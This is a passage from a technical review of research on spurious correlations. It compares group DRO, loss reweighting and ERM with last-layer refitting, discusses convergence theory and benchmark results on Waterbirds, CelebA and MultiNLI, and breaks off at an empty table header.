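To extend the argument to neural networks, they use the fact that a very wide network stays close to its linear approximation throughout training:

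f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f₀(x)

Here f₀ is the network at initialization and ∇f₀(x) is the gradient of its output with respect to all its parameters. This is a linear model with ∇f₀(x) as its input, so the three steps above apply again. Zhai and colleagues prove that the approximation holds at every step of training, even while the weights change, and that its error shrinks as the network gets wider.

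Their results differ by setting:

| Model | Regression, squared loss | Classification, logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Same parameters as ERM | Same direction as ERM, the maximum-margin one |
| Very wide network | Same predictions as ERM in the limit of infinite width | No theorem |
| Very wide network with an L2 penalty, training loss below ε | Predictions within order √ε of ERM's | Same labels as a maximum-margin linear approximation, except close to its boundary |

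No theorem covers the cell closest to Waterbirds. In classification the parameters grow without limit, so the network eventually moves too far from its starting point for the linear approximation to hold. The bottom row covers penalties too small to raise the training loss much. It implies that group DRO and ERM can differ much only if a penalty keeps the network from fitting its training data closely.

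*Contextures* (Zhai, 2025), a doctoral thesis, restates these theorems with a more careful conclusion, that reweighting and ERM give very similar models unless training involves strong regularization, early stopping or a change to the training set. It also explains that every weight must stay positive because a weight of zero deletes an example, and the solution depends on which examples are present. This is consistent with Byrd and Lipton's finding that discarding examples works where weighting them does not. DFR falls outside the theorems because it discards most of the majority examples and fits its last layer on new data with a penalty.

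The thesis repeats the six-image experiment with the logistic loss, and there the match is only approximate. Training stopped when the loss became too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. At that point the parameters, scaled to length one, still differed from ERM's by about 0.06.

### Group DRO with and without strong regularization

Sagawa and colleagues had already reported the same pattern in real networks. They trained ERM and group DRO with standard settings until both fit nearly all the training data, then repeated the runs with either a much stronger L2 penalty or far fewer passes over the data. For the stronger penalty, they raised the coefficient from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, first on the training set and then on the test set.

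| Regularization | Dataset | ERM: train → test | Group DRO: train → test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 → 60.0 | 100.0 → 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9 → 41.1 | 100.0 → 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 → 65.7 | 99.0 → 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 → 21.3 | 97.5 → 84.6 |
| Strong L2 penalty | CelebA | 40.4 → 37.8 | 93.4 → 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 → 6.7 | 74.2 → 86.0 |
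| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 → 25.0 | 85.1 → 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 → 66.0 | 83.3 → 77.7 |

With standard settings, group DRO improves worst-group accuracy over ERM by nothing on CelebA and by 0.7 points on MultiNLI, because every training loss is close to zero and the groups' losses barely differ. Regularization forces the network to fit some training examples poorly. Under ERM these come mostly from the small groups, which group DRO prevents by giving those groups more weight. On MultiNLI, only early stopping had this effect, and a stronger penalty left worst-group accuracy unchanged or lower.

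The gap between group DRO and ERM under regularization overstates what group DRO achieves, because regularization also makes ERM worse. On Waterbirds the strong penalty widens the gap from 17 points to 63, but 39 of the additional 46 points come from ERM's decline. The best Waterbirds results in the table are 86.0% for group DRO and 60.0% for ERM, a difference of 26 points. On CelebA nearly all of the widening comes from group DRO, which rises from 41.1% to 86.7%.

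The Waterbirds result under standard settings does not fit the theory well. Both networks classify every training image correctly, yet group DRO leads by 16.9 points on the test set. The slow 1/log t convergence, the batch normalization and the standard L2 penalty could each account for this, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

The strong-penalty runs can also be consistent with the theory, even though group DRO still classifies 99.1% of the Waterbirds training images correctly on average. The theory requires a penalty that noticeably worsens the training loss, not the training accuracy. A strong penalty keeps the network's scores small, so the network can classify nearly every image correctly and still have a substantial loss.

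### What the theory leaves unexplained

The theory predicts that group DRO's complete predictor matches ERM's, so the two should have the same accuracy before and after refitting. This is roughly true when group DRO trains for too long, as in Izmailov and colleagues' final Waterbirds checkpoint, but their final CelebA checkpoint was still 22 points ahead of ERM.

The theorem does not describe the early-stopped runs, whose large lead over ERM nearly disappeared after refitting. Their last layers must differ a great deal from ERM's, while their features are about equally good. The theorem cannot explain this difference because it concludes that the two networks become identical, and its assumptions exclude early stopping anyway. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that, with early stopping, existing methods can beat ERM on what they call easy tasks, but reply that these methods still do not improve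 on it significantly on more realistic benchmarks, including *WILDS*.

The wide-network results have another problem as an explanation of why the features match. The wider the network, the less each feature changes during training, and in the limit of infinite width the features do not change at all. Group DRO and ERM then share a representation because neither has changed the random one it started with, so the explanation assumes most of what it needs to explain. Zhai and colleagues mention the objection that such "lazy" networks may not resemble ordinary ones, and answer that researchers have still learned a good deal from them about networks that are harder to analyze.

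One could defend the assumption for pretrained networks. If ImageNet or a large body of text has already supplied good features, fine-tuning may need to change them only slightly. The ERM network that Nguyen and colleagues followed on Waterbirds fits this description fairly well, since fifty more passes through the training data raised its refit accuracy by only about four points. But the features are not frozen, since four points is more than any difference between ERM and group DRO that refitting has found on the standard benchmarks.

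The theory also says little about training only the last layer. Whether loss weights matter there depends on whether the frozen features separate the examples used for refitting, and often they do not. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analyze this case for two classes with normally distributed features and the squared loss. Let π be the rare class's share of the data and δ the number of features divided by the number of examples, with δ below 2π. The weight on the rare class that makes the two error rates equal is

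(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) · δ/(2π − δ)

The first term is the ratio of class sizes, which is the usual choice of weight. With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, that ratio is 4 and the formula gives 7, so weights still work but have to be larger than usual. This may help explain why group DRO was so effective when Nguyen and colleagues applied it to the last layer alone on MultiNLI. They had about 62,000 sentence pairs for BERT's 768 features, far too many for a linear layer to fit perfectly.

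### Where the group weights enter the gradients

Since the convergence theorems do not cover early-stopped runs, a natural next step is to compare how the group weights affect each part of the network during training. Take two classes with labels y = +1 and −1. Let hᵢ be the representation of example i, v the parameters of the last layer, φ those of the feature extractor, and pᵢ the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Write Jᵢ for the matrix of derivatives of hᵢ with respect to φ. Group DRO minimizes Σ_g q_g · L_g, and its two gradients are

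last layer: −Σ_g (q_g/n_g) · Σ_{i in g} (1 − pᵢ) · yᵢ · hᵢ

feature extractor: −Σ_g (q_g/n_g) · Σ_{i in g} (1 − pᵢ) · yᵢ · Jᵢᵀv

Group DRO scales each example's contribution to the gradient by q_g/n_g, its group's weight divided by the number of training examples in the group, and this factor is the same for the features and the last layer. In ERM the factor is 1/n for every example. If group DRO gives the four Waterbirds groups equal weight, each waterbird on land counts 21 times as much as under ERM, and each landbird on land about a third as much.

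In the last layer, majority and minority examples pull the background parameter in opposite directions, because the background matches the label in majority examples and contradicts it in minority examples. In the two-feature model, these pulls cancel exactly at the ERM solution. Changing the group weights from 95% and 5% to 50% each makes the minority's pull 19 times as strong as the majority's, so the last layer starts to rely less on the background.

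The feature extractor has no such conflict over the core feature. As long as the last layer gives that feature a positive weight, training on any example from any group pushes that example's value for the feature toward the correct label. Group weights change which examples contribute most to a bird detector, but a network can learn to detect birds from either group. This could explain why group DRO changes the last layer so much and the quality of the core feature so little. This explanation is a conjecture about single training steps, and it ignores that all features share the parameters φ.

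The factor 1 − pᵢ, however, could let group DRO improve the core feature. This factor is close to zero for examples the network already classifies correctly with confidence. In the two-feature model, a typical majority example has 1 − p = 0.7% at the ERM solution because the background is already enough to classify it, so it contributes little to training the core feature. Once group DRO has removed the background from the last layer, the same example has 1 − p = 12%. Even with the majority's lower group weight, the example's total contribution to training the core feature is about nine times as large as before. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* shows a similar competition between the spurious and core features in a small network.

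Group DRO could also weaken the background feature, since minority examples push the extractor to reverse its response to the background. This would barely change the accuracy of a refit last layer, which gives the background little weight anyway. In *Towards Understanding Why Group Robustness Methods Work*, Raymond, Alvarado and colleagues found that networks trained with group robustness methods retain spurious information, as ERM networks do. They attribute the methods' success partly to last layers that ignore this information and partly to representations that keep it separate from the useful features. That separation is a change in the representation, but it need not raise refit accuracy.

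One simplified model lets both stages change and still has an exact solution. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, drop the input and treat each training example's feature vector as a free parameter, which gradient descent adjusts together with the last layer. Suppose the common classes have ten times as many examples as the rare ones. ERM learns to tell the common classes apart after 0.32 units of time and the rare ones after 1. With each class weighted by one over the square root of its size, both take 0.30. The last layer and the features share the same growth factor throughout, and with this weighting both end where they do under ERM.

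A small network they trained on handwritten digits behaved similarly. With the ordinary loss, it distinguished the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With reweighting, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

If the same holds on Waterbirds, reweighting speeds up learning about rare groups in both the features and the last layer, and ERM's features catch up later. That would fit the results of Izmailov and colleagues, who compared early-stopped group DRO with ERM's final checkpoint. However, the model concerns rare classes, not spurious features, and it has no inputs, so it cannot describe how a feature generalizes to a new image.

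### Losses whose weights keep their effect

*An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) cites five earlier papers for the claim that gradient descent on the usual classification loss eventually becomes insensitive to upweighting. Wang and colleagues argue that this insensitivity comes from the loss, not from the use of large networks. They replace the loss's exponential tail, which makes the effect of the importance weights fade, with a polynomial tail that decays as 1/m^α for large margins m. They prove that the limiting linear classifier then depends on the weights.

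In the two-point example with α = 1, each margin grows in proportion to the cube root of its weight. The margin of the example with weight 256 therefore stays 6.35 times as large as the other example's, and the boundary converges to 0.73 instead of returning to 0. The cube root is also why Wang and colleagues' analysis calls for weights equal to the cube of the class imbalance.

They tested the loss on cats and dogs in a ratio of 10 to 1 and on 2% of CelebA, and kept training every network after it reached perfect training accuracy. On both datasets, the weighted polynomial loss gave higher test accuracy than weighted cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, by up to 9 points. On CelebA, combining the polynomial loss with group DRO gave worst-group accuracy 8 points higher than combining group DRO with a competing loss designed for imbalanced data. Early stopping still helped both the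 polynomial loss and cross-entropy.

In *Importance Tempering*, Lu, Izzo and colleagues (2022) keep the exponential tail but move the weight inside the exponent, giving the loss e^(−f·m), where m is the margin and f is a factor set for each group. The factor's effect therefore persists as margins grow. For a common family of nonlinear networks, they prove that training tends toward a solution in which a group with a smaller f must have a larger margin. On a version of CIFAR-10 with classes in a ratio of 1 to 100, accuracy on the worst class rose from 21.5% to 57.2% when they scaled the last layer's parameters for each class, but only to 25.9% when they scaled the features instead. When groups do not coincide with classes, as on Waterbirds, only scaling the features is possible.

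Both papers evaluate networks with their original last layers, so the gains show that loss weights can have a lasting effect at zero training error, but they don't show whether the features improved.

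## The case that ordinary features sometimes fall short

The refitting results on Waterbirds and CelebA depend on ERM having learned the core feature. Under some conditions ERM's features fall short, and a loss that improved them would be valuable. There is much less evidence on whether group DRO's features are any better under those conditions.

### Why a noisy core feature gets little weight

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, trace the problem to noise. In the simplest version of their model, the label y is a number, c is the core feature and s is the spurious feature:

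y = c + ε_core

s = y + ε_spu in training, but s = ε_spu at test time

The core noise ε_core, with variance η_core², is the part of the label that the core feature cannot predict. The spurious noise ε_spu, with variance η_spu², is the mismatch between the spurious feature and the label. Waterbirds has a core noise of zero and a spurious noise of 5%, the share of training images in which the background does not match the label.

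A model that puts weight a on c and weight 1 − a on s makes an error of a · ε_core − (1 − a) · ε_spu. The average squared error is a²η_core² + (1 − a)²η_spu², which is smallest at

a = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

ERM therefore uses both features and gives more weight to the less noisy one. It learns the core feature even when a strong shortcut is available because the two together predict the label better than the shortcut alone. But if the core feature is the noisier of the two, ERM gives it little weight.

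Suppose the network has two linear layers, and the first can output only one feature. That layer learns the mixture a · c + (1 − a) · s. At test time s is pure noise, and a refit last layer can only multiply the mixture by a number. Multiplying by 1/a restores the core feature to full strength, but it also amplifies the noise from s, and the squared error becomes η_core² · (1 + η_core²/η_spu²). A smaller multiplier adds less noise but recovers less of the core feature.

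For example, let c have variance 1 and let the last layer use the best possible multiplier:

| | Core noise 0.1, spurious noise 0.4 | Core noise 0.4, spurious noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weight on the core feature | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Best multiplier | 1.22 | 1.92 |
| Squared error after refitting | 0.12 | 1.02 |
| Squared error using c alone | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Squared error when always predicting zero | 1.10 | 1.40 |

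In the left column, refitting removes nearly all of the error that the core feature could remove, but in the right column it removes only 38%.

Ye and colleagues prove bounds for a version with many features, unlimited data and infinitely small training steps. If the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the refit error after training for time t is at most 1 + η_core²/η_spu² times the best possible error, plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. After long training it is therefore less than twice the best possible. If the core noise is larger, the refit error ends up at least

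1 + (η_core² / 2η_spu²) · min(1, κ)

times the best possible. The number κ depends on how strongly the first layer responds to the core features, and the bound says little when κ is small.

A second mixture with different proportions would solve the problem. A last layer can compute c exactly from 0.2c + 0.8s and 0.5c + 0.5s by taking 2.67 times the second minus 1.67 times the first. Freeze then Train, the method that gives the paper its title, relies on this. It freezes some features chosen without labels, trains the rest with ERM, and refits the last layer on all of them. In the linear model, its error approaches the best possible for almost any noise levels if it freezes enough features. A pretrained ResNet-50 with 2,048 features may already contain many different mixtures, so the one-feature example probably exaggerates the danger for such networks.

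The theory does not favor group DRO either. Ye and colleagues argue that ERM fails here because it relies on the training labels, and that other robust losses are unlikely to help for the same reason.

### Experiments with mislabeled birds

To test the theory on Waterbirds, Ye and colleagues mislabeled the bird in between 0% and 10% of the training images, while keeping the label matched to the background in 95% of them. They refit the last layer of every network on validation data with the same rate of wrong labels, then scored the networks on correct labels. Because wrong labels make the usual four groups unreliable, they used two groups, one for each background, so their worst-group figures are not comparable with the earlier ones.

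The comparison includes two robust losses that need no group labels in training. CVaR-DRO minimizes the average loss over the worst-classified examples, here the worst fifth. JTT (Just Train Twice) trains one network with ERM, then a second with extra weight on the examples the first misclassified. The pretrained features in the table come from ImageNet training alone.

| Wrong labels | Pretrained features | ERM | CVaR-DRO | JTT | Freeze then Train |
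|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.2 | 95.0 | 94.3 | 93.3 | 94.5 |
| 4% | 92.6 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 85.3 | 92.9 |
| 6% | 93.0 | 90.8 | 77.8 | 86.8 | 92.8 |
| 10% | 93.1 | 87.6 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 92.4 |

ERM training improves the pretrained features by 1.8 points when the labels are correct, but makes them 5.5 points worse when 10% of the labels are wrong. It becomes harmful between 4% and 6% wrong labels, about where wrong labels become more common than mismatched backgrounds, which fits the theory well. The pretrained features stay near 93% with last layers fitted on the same noisy labels, so noise in the refitting data cannot explain ERM's decline, and ERM training evidently damaged the representation.

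The damage was smaller on CelebA, where ERM's benefit over pretrained features shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5 but stayed positive. It was larger on Dominoes, a synthetic dataset in which each image combines a car or truck with a handwritten digit, which is the spurious feature. Depending on the two noise levels, ERM training on Dominoes raised refit accuracy by as much as 6.7 points or lowered it by as much as 12.

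The label noise that Ye and colleagues added to Waterbirds falls disproportionately on the minority groups. To keep the background matching the label in 95% of images, they had to take half of the relabeled images from those groups. At the 10% noise level, that is about 240 of the 480 relabeled images, and the minority groups contain only 240 images in total. Every waterbird on land is then labeled "landbird", every landbird on water is labeled "waterbird", and the only images whose labels contradict their backgrounds are mislabeled majority images. Random errors at the same rate would affect about 24 minority images. The 10% result shows that ERM's features can fail, but in a setting where no correctly labeled image contradicts the shortcut.

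Group DRO would probably do worse than ERM on these data. If it formed groups from the given labels, its minority groups would contain only mislabeled images, and it would give those images extra weight.

The low scores for CVaR-DRO are not evidence about its features in general. Its worst-group and average accuracy are both exactly 77.8% at three noise levels (6%, 8% and 10%). Landbirds make up 4,510 of the 5,794 test images, also 77.8%, and their share is the same on both backgrounds. A model that labels every bird a landbird would get these scores. The refit balanced the backgrounds but not the classes, so a last layer that got no useful signal from the features would tend to predict the more common class.

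This is a training failure, and the settings may have caused it. Ye and colleagues took them from earlier work on JTT. On Waterbirds, the weight decay (the strength of the L2 penalty) was 1.0, compared with 0.001 for ERM. JTT used the same penalty, and its 78.6% is barely better than always predicting one class. Where CVaR-DRO trained successfully, at noise levels up to 4%, its refit accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of ERM's. On CelebA, where training did not collapse, both robust losses trailed ERM at every noise level. These results give no evidence that robust losses repair the features ERM damages.

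### Group DRO on unseen domains

Ye and colleagues tested group DRO on three other datasets, PACS, Office-Home and VLCS. Each contains images of the same classes from four domains, such as photographs, paintings and sketches. They trained on three domains, using each domain as a group, then refit the last layer on the fourth and measured accuracy there. The datasets have no deliberately added spurious feature.

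| Dataset | ERM, refit | Group DRO, refit | Difference | Freeze then Train, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 91.7 | 93.0 | +1.3 | 94.1 |
| Office-Home | 76.6 | 78.6 | +2.0 | 79.4 |
| VLCS | 83.3 | 83.5 | +0.2 | 85.6 |

This is the clearest evidence in these comparisons that group DRO can slightly improve a representation. The gain is fairly consistent, with group DRO scoring higher on nine of the twelve unseen domains, lower on two and the same on one. On Office-Home, it scored higher on all four domains, by 0.7 to 3.2 points.

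The evidence is limited because the figures have no error bars and every method used default settings from an existing benchmark suite. Those settings can matter a lot. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features with the same relation to the label in every environment, scored 19 points below ERM on PACS, although the two were almost level on Waterbirds. Differences of one or two points could easily come from tuning.

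Freeze then Train improved on ERM by 2.3 to 2.8 points, more than group DRO did on any of the three datasets. It preserves some pretrained features and trains the rest with ERM, so ERM alone may be losing useful information during fine-tuning. Group DRO may lose less of that information, in which case its gain would have little to do with rare groups.

### Shortcuts that hide the core feature

A core feature can also be weakened without noise. Kirichenko and colleagues built their own versions of Dominoes, with correctly labeled core features, and trained a small residual network on them from random weights. The top half of each image showed the spurious feature, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half showed the core feature, which was a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck, depending on the version. The top digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

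At 95% and 99%, a refit last layer came close to the accuracy of a network trained on the core feature alone. At 100%, the original networks had a worst-group accuracy of zero on all three versions, and the results of refitting varied with the core feature. Refitting recovered about 99% for the 7s and 9s. For the cars and trucks, it did about as well as refitting a network trained only on the digits, which reached 61.4%, so training on the vehicle images had added almost nothing that a linear layer could use to tell cars from trucks.

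High accuracy after refitting also does not prove that a network learned anything about clothing. Refit features separated coats from dresses well even at 100%, but a network trained only on 0s and 1s reached 92.1% on the same task. General features for strokes and outlines are apparently enough to tell the two apart.

The decline is more gradual on ColorMNIST, where the task is to recognize pairs of digits and the color of the digit is the spurious feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small convolutional network at different levels of correlation:

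| Color matches class in training | Worst group, as trained | Worst group, refit |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 94.5 | – |
| 80% | 85.1 | 93.8 |
| 90% | 66.0 | 92.6 |
| 95% | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| 99.5% | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 77.3 |

When the correlation is 95%, as in Waterbirds, refitting ends about three points below a network trained without the correlation. At 99.5%, the gap is 14 points. Some minority examples remain at that level, so group DRO could in principle close part of the gap by improving the features.

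Pretraining probably explains much of why the standard benchmarks show no such gap. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained on Waterbirds from random weights, refitting reached only 53.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 92.9% after ImageNet pretraining. On CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images, the figures were 85.0% and 88.3%. The claim that ERM learns good features therefore depends partly on pretraining, especially when the dataset is small.

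### Why the shortcut wins, and whether group DRO could change that

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* analyzes how a shortcut can suppress a harder feature. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a minority of cases, whose share is λ. The remaining numbers are random.

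A network with one hidden layer, trained with ERM on fresh examples at every step, goes through two main phases.

1. The weights on the shortcut grow exponentially. The weights on the XOR pattern can grow at a similar rate, but they start much further behind, and more so when d is large.
2. The shortcut soon classifies the majority examples with confidence, which removes most of the pressure to learn the XOR pattern.

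If λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows, majority accuracy approaches 100% and minority accuracy approaches zero.

With a fixed λ, the minority can eventually stop the shortcut's growth. In a simplified version with a single neuron, growth stops when the typical margin reaches γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ). For λ = 5%, γ is 2.94, the same log-odds that ERM used as its weight on s in the two-feature model. The core weight, starting from a small value w₀, then overtakes the shortcut's weight after a time of roughly

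ln(√γ / w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ)

With w₀ = 0.01, this takes 404 units of time if the minority share is 0.1%, 59 at 1%, 18 at 5% and 11 at 20%. The formula describes one idealized neuron, so the ratios between these times are more informative than the times. In a simulation with d = 100 and a minority share of 10%, the shortcut still suppressed the XOR pattern, but at larger shares several neurons learned the pattern after about 500 steps.

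Group DRO has its best theoretical chance of improving the features in this model. When every batch is new, increasing the minority's share of the loss has the same average effect on the gradient as increasing its share of the data. Raising the minority's effective share from 0.1% to 5% would make the core feature overtake the shortcut about 22 times sooner. With equal weight on the majority and minority, the shortcut would no longer predict the label, leaving the ordinary XOR problem, which the network can learn. According to the paper, discarding majority data also raises λ and should slow the shortcut's early growth.

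Real training sets are finite, though, and a network can memorize a few heavily weighted minority examples without learning a general feature. The model also partly supports the view that refitting is enough. At larger fixed minority shares, ERM learns the XOR pattern too. In the simulations, separate sets of neurons represented the core feature and the shortcut, and refitting can repair that kind of network.

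When the correlation is perfect, group DRO loses its advantage because the minority groups have no examples and therefore no loss to weight. In the Dominoes data with a 100% correlation, only the two majority groups remain, so group DRO can do little more than balance the two classes, and the weights alone cannot show that the digit is unreliable.

The case is different if only one minority group is missing. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* reports an experiment on another version of ColorMNIST in which one of the two minority groups had no training examples and the other made up 10% of the data. ERM reached 9.7% on the worst group and group DRO reached 44.1%. The remaining minority group could still provide evidence that color was unreliable. Both scores use the networks' original last layers, so they do not isolate the features. A more direct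 test of the opposing view would refit the last layers of ERM and group DRO networks trained on ColorMNIST at a correlation of 99.5%, where ERM's features are clearly worse and every group still has some examples.

### Penalties on the representation

A loss that acts directly on the features might succeed where reweighting examples does not. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* proposes SCER, which adds such a loss to group DRO. SCER computes the average representation of each group. The difference between the averages of groups with the same label but different backgrounds gives a spurious direction, and the difference between those with the same background but different labels gives a core direction. The loss penalizes the last layer's weights for aligning with the spurious direction and rewards them for aligning with the core direction, in proportion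 to the size of each difference.

In its own comparisons, SCER improved on group DRO on every dataset. The table adds the refit ERM results of Kirichenko and colleagues:

| Dataset | Group DRO | SCER | ERM features, last layer refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78.6 | 91.2 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | 89.0 | 91.4 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 76.0 | 76.8 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments | 70.6 | 74.0 | 70.1 |

The 12.6-point gain on Waterbirds mostly reflects a weak baseline, since early-stopped group DRO reached 90.7% in Izmailov and colleagues' experiments. SCER scores 2 to 4 points above refit ERM on the other three datasets, but the figures come from different experiments that fitted the last layer on different data. On MultiNLI, Nguyen and colleagues reached 77.9% with ERM features and a last layer fitted with group DRO, which is higher than SCER's score. The CelebA and CivilComments results are more consistent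 with a real improvement in the features, as is the result on ColorMNIST with a 99% correlation, where SCER reached 56.0% and group DRO 38.7%.

The penalty also acts on the last layer, so these gains could come from there rather than from better features. SCER's theory assumes that the representations in each group are normally distributed with the same spread. Under that assumption, a refit last layer can be perpendicular to the spurious direction, in which case the spurious difference adds nothing to the error, however large it is. Shrinking that difference helps a refit network only if the spurious direction overlaps with the core direction.

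Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, provide a more direct test, because they refit every version of their method in the same way. ProME divides the training examples into two halves according to how closely each one resembles the average example of its class. It then adds a penalty that encourages the network to perform similarly on both halves. The method needs no group labels for training the features, but it uses them to refit the last layer on validation data. The Waterbirds results are averages over three runs:

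| Version | Worst group before refitting | Worst group after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Halves based on resemblance, with penalty | 78.9 | 90.3 |
| Halves based on loss, with penalty | 81.2 | 91.6 |
| Halves based on a separate, frozen network | 69.0 | 90.6 |
| No penalty | 73.0 | 90.7 |

The two halves are equally large, so without the penalty the loss is an ordinary average and the last row is close to ERM. The penalty adds 5.9 points before refitting and subtracts 0.4 after it. Refitting shrinks the spread across the four versions from 12.2 points to 1.3, which is within the variation between runs. On CivilComments, with a shorter training schedule, the spread falls from 10.0 points to 0.3. Group DRO's advantage over ERM disappeared in the same way.

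In another of their Waterbirds comparisons, a difference remained after refitting, with 90.3% for halves based on resemblance and 86.8% for halves based on loss. However, the resemblance version used group labels to compute its class averages. In the table's more closely matched comparison, the halves based on loss scored higher.

ProME's headline score on CivilComments is 78.7%, compared with 70.1% for DFR, but the DFR figure comes from another paper. In the controlled test, the different ways of training the features ended within 0.3 points of each other, so the 8.6-point lead probably comes more from how Wang, Li and colleagues fit the last layer and choose the network than from the penalty.

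The CelebA results suggest that selecting a checkpoint after the refit instead of before it improves worst-group accuracy. Refitting a single saved checkpoint gave 86.9%. Refitting several checkpoints and keeping the one with the best validation result gave 89.3% with one set of candidates and 89.9% with another. This gain of two to three points is larger than any average advantage that group DRO's features have shown over ERM's after refitting.

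## Experiments that balance the features and the classifier separately

If a network needs extra weight on rare groups to learn good features, a network trained that way should still outperform an ordinary one after both get a balanced last layer. Izmailov and colleagues found almost no such advantage, but they varied only how the features were learned and refit every last layer in the same way. Other researchers varied both stages and got less uniform results, though some of them studied imbalances that involve no spurious feature.

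### Rare classes and unseen domains

The idea of training the features and the classifier separately comes from work on rare classes. The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) credits *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Kang, Xie and colleagues, 2019) with introducing it. That paper used three image datasets in which a few classes are common and many are rare. One of them, ImageNet-LT, has 1,000 classes with between 5 and 1,280 training images each.

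Kang and colleagues sampled training images so that the probability of drawing from a class with n images was proportional to n^q. With q = 1, every image is equally likely, as in ERM, so the largest class of ImageNet-LT comes up 256 times as often as the smallest. With q = 1/2 it comes up 16 times as often, and with q = 0 all classes come up equally often. A fourth scheme moved gradually from the first scheme to the third. When they trained the features and the classifier together, the more balanced schemes did better on test sets with the same number of images per class, and the gradual scheme did best.

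They then froze each set of features and changed only the classifier. One method trained a new classifier for ten passes through the training data with class-balanced sampling. Another required no training and divided each class's last-layer weight vector w by ‖w‖^τ, with τ between 0 and 1, because ordinary sampling gives common classes longer weight vectors. With the classifier balanced in these ways, ordinary sampling gave the best features. *Feature Generation for Long-tail Classification* (2021) cites a second study that also found that balancing the whole network's training harms the features.

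The pattern resembles the one for group DRO on Waterbirds, except that here the rare examples form whole classes. A classifier can correct for a rare class by predicting it more often, but this does not correct for a misleading background.

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, studied networks with more parameters than training examples, which often do badly on rare subgroups. They kept the learned features fixed and either retrained the classification layer or changed the threshold at which the network predicts a class. Both corrections reduced the error on the worst subgroup, and they concluded that in certain settings the bias can be confined to the classification layer.

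Changing the threshold is an even smaller intervention than refitting because it leaves every weight unchanged, but it works only for some failures. In the two-feature model, the minority cases with label +1 have an average score of −0.94 and those with label −1 average +0.94, so any shift that helps the first group harms the second. A new threshold should help more on CelebA, where the worst group, blond men, belongs to the class that the network predicts too rarely.

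Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) argue in *Domain-Adjusted Regression* that, for domains absent from training, ERM may already learn sufficient features and the difficulty lies in fitting a robust linear predictor to them. Their experiment implies that retraining only the last layer on a little data from the new domain gives excellent accuracy. Their method, DARE, adjusts each domain's features to a common form and then learns only a linear predictor. It did as well as earlier methods or better. Even if ERM's features are good enough, another loss could still produce slightly better ones, as group DRO perhaps did on the unseen domains that Ye and colleagues tested.

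### Four kinds of shift

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, think this conclusion holds for some kinds of imbalance and not for others. They trained more than 10,000 networks on twelve datasets of photographs, text, chest X-rays and clinical notes. Their analysis treats an input as a core part c and an attribute a, such as the background, and uses Bayes' theorem to split the probability of a label y into three factors:

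P(y | c, a) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] · [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] · P(y)

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which should be the same in training and test data. The second compares how common the attribute is among examples with this label with how common it is overall. The third is how common the label is.

Waterbirds shows how the last two factors combine, if the background depends on the bird only through its class. The background is land for 95% of landbirds and 5% of waterbirds, which gives odds of 19 to 1 in favor of "landbird". Landbirds are also 3.3 times as common as waterbirds. Together the two factors give odds of 62 to 1, which is the ratio of 3,498 landbirds on land to 56 waterbirds on land. Balancing the classes removes only the factor of 3.3, while balancing the groups removes both factors.

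Yang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of shift between training and test data. Each example in the table is a dataset to which they attribute only that kind:

| Shift | What is uneven in the training data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute is more common with one label than with the others | MetaShift: cats are more often indoors, dogs more often outdoors |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attribute values are rare | MultiNLI: only 7% of pairs contain a negation word |
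| Class imbalance | Some labels are rare | MIMICNotes: about 10% of hospital stays have the rarer outcome |
| Unseen attributes | Some attribute values never occur | Living17: the test animals belong to subclasses absent from training |

Many datasets have several kinds, and Waterbirds has the first three. MultiNLI's classification may be surprising, since most pairs with a negation word are contradictions. Yang and colleagues measure the strength of a spurious correlation by normalized mutual information, which is 0 when attribute and label are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. It is 0.67 for Waterbirds, but only 0.04 for MultiNLI because few of its pairs contain a negation word.

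### Nine combinations on twelve datasets

Yang and colleagues trained the feature extractor in three ways: ordinary training, balanced sampling, and loss weights inversely proportional to group size. They trained the classifier in the same three ways, which makes nine combinations. They then sorted the datasets by their dominant shift and averaged the results within each kind. The changes in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points, were:

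| | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Unseen attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
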